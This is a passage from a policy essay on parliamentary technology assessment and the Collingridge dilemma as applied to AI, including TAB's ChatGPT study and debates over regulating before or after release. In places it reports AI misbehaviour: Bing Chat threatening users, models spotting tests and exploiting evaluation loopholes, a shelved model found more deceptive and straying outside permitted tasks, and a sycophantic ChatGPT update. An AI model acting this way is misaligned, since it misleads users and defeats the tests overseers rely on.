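Staying close to legislators does not guarantee that an office survives. Germany's TAB, where party groups propose topics, and France's OPECST, which is made up of legislators, have both survived. But the Italian office did not, even though it was itself a parliamentary committee. The Danish case suggests that respect for an office's work will not save it if legislators seldom ask for any.

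### TAB's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By early February 2023, it had 100 million monthly active users, and politicians in three German state parliaments and the European Parliament had given speeches written by it. On 10 February, the Bundestag's research committee commissioned a study, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023).

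The committee published the result on 21 April, ten weeks after commissioning it and less than five months after the release. This was very fast for a parliamentary office, and Albrecht (2023) explains in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that there was no time to commission outside reports. He relied mainly on published literature and two online workshops with other technology assessors, the first held nine days before the formal commission. Because there was little research on ChatGPT outside technical questions, he drew more than usual on social networks and online media. He aimed to collect knowledge and critical questions quickly, and put less weight on established evidence. Even so, the subject changed while he was writing, when OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March.

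The study assessed the model's effects but did not test it. Albrecht reported other people's tests, including one in which ChatGPT generated the claim that 10 kg of iron weighs more than 10 kg of feathers. OpenAI soon updated the system to improve its mathematics, but Albrecht could not check within the study whether the update had worked.

He expected the models to automate some writing and programming work, including in occupations that computers had hardly affected before. His scenarios included assistants built into office software, chatbots for people with mental health problems, automated journalism, and chatbots in place of search engines. He also warned of more convincing phishing, large amounts of computer-written text that readers could not recognise as such, and a general loss of trust in information.

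Nearly all of this has happened to some degree, but that shows less foresight than it seems to. Some of it had already begun when the study came out. For example, Microsoft's search engine Bing already had a chatbot. The forecasts were also mostly about what could happen, with no scale or timing, so they could hardly have been wrong.

The technical forecasts are easier to check. Albrecht identified three trends, all of which continued: models that handle images and sound as well as text, models connected to other software, and smaller models that do the same work with less energy. But he questioned whether developers should keep making models larger, because he thought the likely progress would not justify the resources. Developers did make them larger, and the models improved enormously, though not only because of their size. He also expected the cost of using models to rise. Subscriptions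 to the strongest models did become more expensive, but the price of any given level of performance fell steeply.

The committee immediately used the study as the basis for a public session on 26 April, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). The agenda published by the Bundestag (2023) lists Albrecht first among the invited experts. The study informed debate, and Albrecht had meant it more to raise questions than to propose measures, although he did call greater transparency, recognisable AI output and protection of users' data especially urgent. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act, which left less for a national parliament to decide.

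Assessment could in principle have started earlier. Selected testers had been using GPT-3, the model family's previous generation, since 2020, and its abilities had already attracted attention. But constructive assessment requires influencing the design, which would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. Albrecht notes that the company would not disclose even the size of GPT-4 or the details of its training data.

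### Later studies of general-purpose AI

Other offices took longer. EPTA's joint report, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), appeared in October, and the Rathenau Instituut's *Generatieve AI* (2023) followed in December. The Dutch interior ministry had asked for the second report, and the researchers used literature, workshops and interviews, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Rathenau Scan* (2024). They concluded that generative AI worsens known problems such as discrimination and disinformation and adds new risks, including risks to intellectual property and human development. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, the research coordinator Linda Kool urged politicians to act at once but warned that "it takes time before policies will have an effect". Until then, people and organisations would have to decide for themselves whether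 they could use the technology responsibly. Her warning illustrates the control horn of the Collingridge dilemma one year after ChatGPT's release.

The French report came two years after the release. Both chambers had requested it, which is rare, and OPECST (2024) examined it on 28 November 2024. At a 2026 meeting, OPECST heard that the report had anticipated some current developments but that others were arriving "faster than we imagined". On 30 April 2026, OPECST (2026) considered the conclusions of a new public hearing on AI.

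*Generative AI and scientific development* (García Higuera, 2025) describes a STOA workshop on AI in science. In November 2025, STOA also asked whether generative AI was reaching its limits (STOA, 2025). It contrasted optimists, who expected more data and computing power to make the models accurate, with pessimists, who saw progress slowing. Models have kept improving quickly since then, so the pessimists' case now looks weaker.

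TAB's most substantial recent work in this area is a study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. It examines gaps in the law and possible responses by the state, industry and civil society. TAB's *Digital society and economy* page lists the study under March 2026, so the Bundestag received it about nine years after the first deepfakes appeared in 2017 (TAB, 2026). Another TAB study, on AI in education, was still running at the end of 2025.

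Technology assessors have also begun to use AI in their own work. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) describe how TAB has used a language model to find topics in large collections of text and has developed chatbots to help researchers start on new subjects. These tools could make assessments faster, but they also see a risk of narrower perspectives and dependence on commercial suppliers. Such dependence would be a small-scale example of the entrenchment that TAB is meant to warn about.

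All of these studies came after the release of the technology they assessed. The delay is clearest with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using other software. In 2023 Albrecht described an add-on that let ChatGPT send emails as well as write them. Companies already sell AI agents. The Bundestag's committee approved a study of their potential and risks in June 2026, as part of a programme that runs to the end of 2027.

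## How is this history used for and against assessing AI before release?

Writers on AI governance propose three policies in response to the problem Collingridge described. Some would act early, because people soon come to depend on a new technology. Others would rely on experience, because early predictions fail. A third group wants governments and companies to make decisions they can reverse. Many of these writers never mention Collingridge, but their arguments take much the same form.

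### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers.

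Bengio and colleagues do not cite Collingridge for the evidence dilemma. Their main reason for not waiting is the harm that could occur in the meantime, even if the technology stayed easy to change, whereas Collingridge feared that it would become hard to change. They also note that bad rules can become entrenched. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives an example from early computer law, a 1984 US act that, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend any policy, so anyone who cites the evidence dilemma as a case for early regulation is adding that conclusion.

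In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue for acting early, also without citing Collingridge. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that limited evidence can justify postponing the ban but is a reason to require the label immediately, because the label produces evidence.

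They propose 15 such measures for AI, including registration of the largest models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Critics of waiting doubt that the evidence will arrive if governments hold off. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than subtle ones, and the companies that regulation would affect pay for much of the research. Tobacco companies spent years calling for more proof, which is a good reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for more evidence, though the request may still be reasonable.

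The main objection is that process rules have greater drawbacks than Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns that compliance costs can protect established firms and that prescriptive rules can freeze early assumptions into law. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome of the 15 measures. This reply is convincing for those developers, and a threshold based on computing power or cost would exempt most small ones. A more serious limitation is that most of the measures would record what a developer knows about its own model. Monitoring use and reporting incidents would reveal the most about a model's effects on society, but they produce evidence mainly after release.

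*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* quotes Collingridge and presents the EU's AI Act as a way out of his dilemma. The Act sets rules early but also provides ways to learn, such as regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under supervision and officials can stop the test if serious problems appear.

The paper supports its case with the history of other industries. After the drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in over 10,000 babies, the US Congress required rigorous clinical trials. In 1959, the risk of a fatal crash for air passengers in the United States and Canada was about 1 in 25,000 per flight. It is now about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. These cases are good evidence that strict regulation and innovation can coexist, but weaker evidence for regulating early, because much of the tightening in both industries followed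 deaths and injuries.

A better argument for assessment before release is that thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without more safety data. But she wanted to know what the drug did to the people who took it, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a trial with users rather than a test of the model.

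### Relying on experience

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a well-known case against early control in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they appear, through the courts, existing law and changing habits. He discussed the Collingridge dilemma by name in a 2018 essay on why law lags behind technology.

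Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more favorable to regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they adopt the view of the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that ex ante approaches are "poorly suited to AI", because the risks are so hard to determine before people use a system. This is the prediction side of Collingridge's dilemma, although they don't mention him. They also reject attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Collingridge called this situation "decision under ignorance".

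They think liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit damage. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than restrictions on what the model will write. Testing the model would miss the harm for the same reason.

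Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to gather evidence early. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are also on Casper and colleagues' list. The two groups disagree over whether to restrict a model before anyone has shown that it does harm.

The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" limits on what companies release. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it resembles earlier technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

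The pair answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that limits on release gain at most a few months, because competitors soon match the leading models, and that enforcing the limits for longer would require ever wider government powers. They recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, but later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Similarly, automated tools for finding software flaws were free to anyone, including attackers, yet they became a core part of defence.

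Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluation before release can give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. This weakens their case against limits on release, because a delay of a few months would help a hospital a good deal if it used the time to fix its software.

### Keeping decisions reversible

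Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want binding rules that regulators revise as they learn, an approach borrowed from environmental management. They start from the slowness of law, but their remedy is close to Collingridge's corrigibility. They use the EU AI Act as an example of the older approach. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models midway through. Reuel and Undheim wrongly say the Act has no provision for updating the amount of training computation that triggers its strictest duties for these models. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend that threshold.

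The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that deep uncertainty about AI is a reason for government to preserve its options. Collingridge wanted to keep several technologies available, and these two aims can conflict. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives users another technology to choose from but removes the government's option to order a recall.

If-then commitments are AI companies' version of reversible decisions. A company states in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability in tests, the company will add specified safeguards or hold the model back. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of these contain such commitments. Companies don't have to forecast a model's abilities years ahead, because they don't have to act until a test shows the dangerous ability.

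This approach works only if the tests are reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Chesterman also observes that a small number of companies make many of the decisions about what to build and when to release it, and may have little reason to act for a common purpose. A company that sets its own trigger can also change it. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge a similar danger in adaptive regulation, because companies have more opportunities to influence rules that officials can easily revise.

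Outside assessors and legal duties would make a trigger for action harder to change, and several layers of safeguards would reduce the damage from a missed result. But some effects have no obvious trigger. For example, it is hard to imagine a test of a model that would lead a government to act because children were learning less.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger students gained most.

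*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the teaching website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

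If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the loss at the university would move one from the middle to about the 36th. These figures are not directly comparable, because a mathematics test and a final course grade measure different work, and a standard deviation depends on how widely a particular group's scores vary. The trials also differed in the products used, the students' ages and the role of teachers. They therefore cannot show that AI tutoring works in Sierra Leone and fails in America, or that one tutor is better than another.

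They do show how poorly one result would have predicted the next. An official who had seen only the Sierra Leone trial might have expected the university students to gain. Tests of the model alone would not have corrected that mistake, because they could have shown whether the tutor solved problems correctly and explained them clearly, but not whether students would open it, have a teacher to guide them, or rely on it instead of thinking for themselves.

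This supports Collingridge's view of prediction, but the Sierra Leone trial needed only eight weeks of use, so a developer could run a similar trial with a finished product before general release. Governments would then learn about that effect while the product was still easy to change. They would have to repeat the trial for other kinds of school and other ways of using the tutor, and a general-purpose model has many uses besides tutoring.

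### What developers can find out before release

Some faults do show up in a laboratory. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. No customer depended on the model yet, so the company could correct the mistake easily, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

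This was a limited success for assessment before release. OpenAI chose the standard and ran the tests. It tested for bad behaviour by the model, so it could have missed other harms, such as a perfectly obedient AI tutor leaving students worse off.

The EU AI Act requires both kinds of assessment. Most providers of general-purpose models must document how they tested them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code of practice that providers can sign to show compliance is narrower. Signatories must always examine four dangers (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear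 weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but they need not always examine effects on schooling or employment.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the review by Bengio and colleagues, gives 2 August 2026 as the planned start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The Act's fundamental rights impact assessments come closer to technology assessment, but certain organisations that use high-risk systems must carry them out. Bengio and colleagues mistakenly assign this duty to developers.

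Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, cite Collingridge and propose a way to study social effects even earlier. In the experiments they suggest, volunteers experience a simulated future technology while researchers vary its design or the rules around it and measure what the volunteers do. From 2016, for example, they asked people how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid hitting someone. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they wanted cars that protected their passengers. A later online version collected over 40 million decisions from around the world.

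In other experiments, run before chatbots were common, people cooperated less with machine partners than with humans because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. That finding may now be useful to companies whose AI agents negotiate with customers.

Rahwan and colleagues recognise that they cannot check such results against the real world until the technology exists, if it ever does. People are also poor at predicting their own feelings, even in situations they know well. The method works best for questions researchers already know to ask, so it would have been little help against leaded petrol in 1908. For AI tutors, a simulation might have revealed that students preferred answers over hints. It would probably have been worse at predicting that students in Tennessee would hardly use the tutor, because volunteers in an experiment use whatever the researcher gives them.

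### Which models can a company take back?

These gaps in foresight matter less when mistakes are easier to correct after release. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew the update within days. But users' habits can make a hosted model harder to change or withdraw. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT that August, so many users complained that the company soon restored access for paying customers.

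Withdrawing one hosted model is still much easier than withdrawing general-purpose AI. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, 2026). Many of them could switch to another company's model, but giving up AI altogether would mean reorganising work. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too rapidly for regulators to step in before it was too late. However, three quarters of US businesses do not use AI, and the Census Bureau figures do not measure how many of the rest rely on it for anything important. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that only 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect on operating profit.

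Investment may be entrenching AI faster than use is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, *Fortune*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company expects to grow, and its revenue had risen twelvefold in a year, but a firm with such obligations has a strong reason to resist any rule that would reduce demand.

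The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it on the day of release. Websites can remove the files, which will stop some casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep running and sharing it. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards and do not have to install later fixes. In Collingridge's terms, no amount of spending on control will bring every copy back. Open release also has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and people can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect.

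Open models also limit what a developer achieves by withdrawing a hosted one. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap for cybersecurity. So if a company withdrew its best model because it helped attackers break into computers, defenders might have about half a year before an open model could give attackers the same help.
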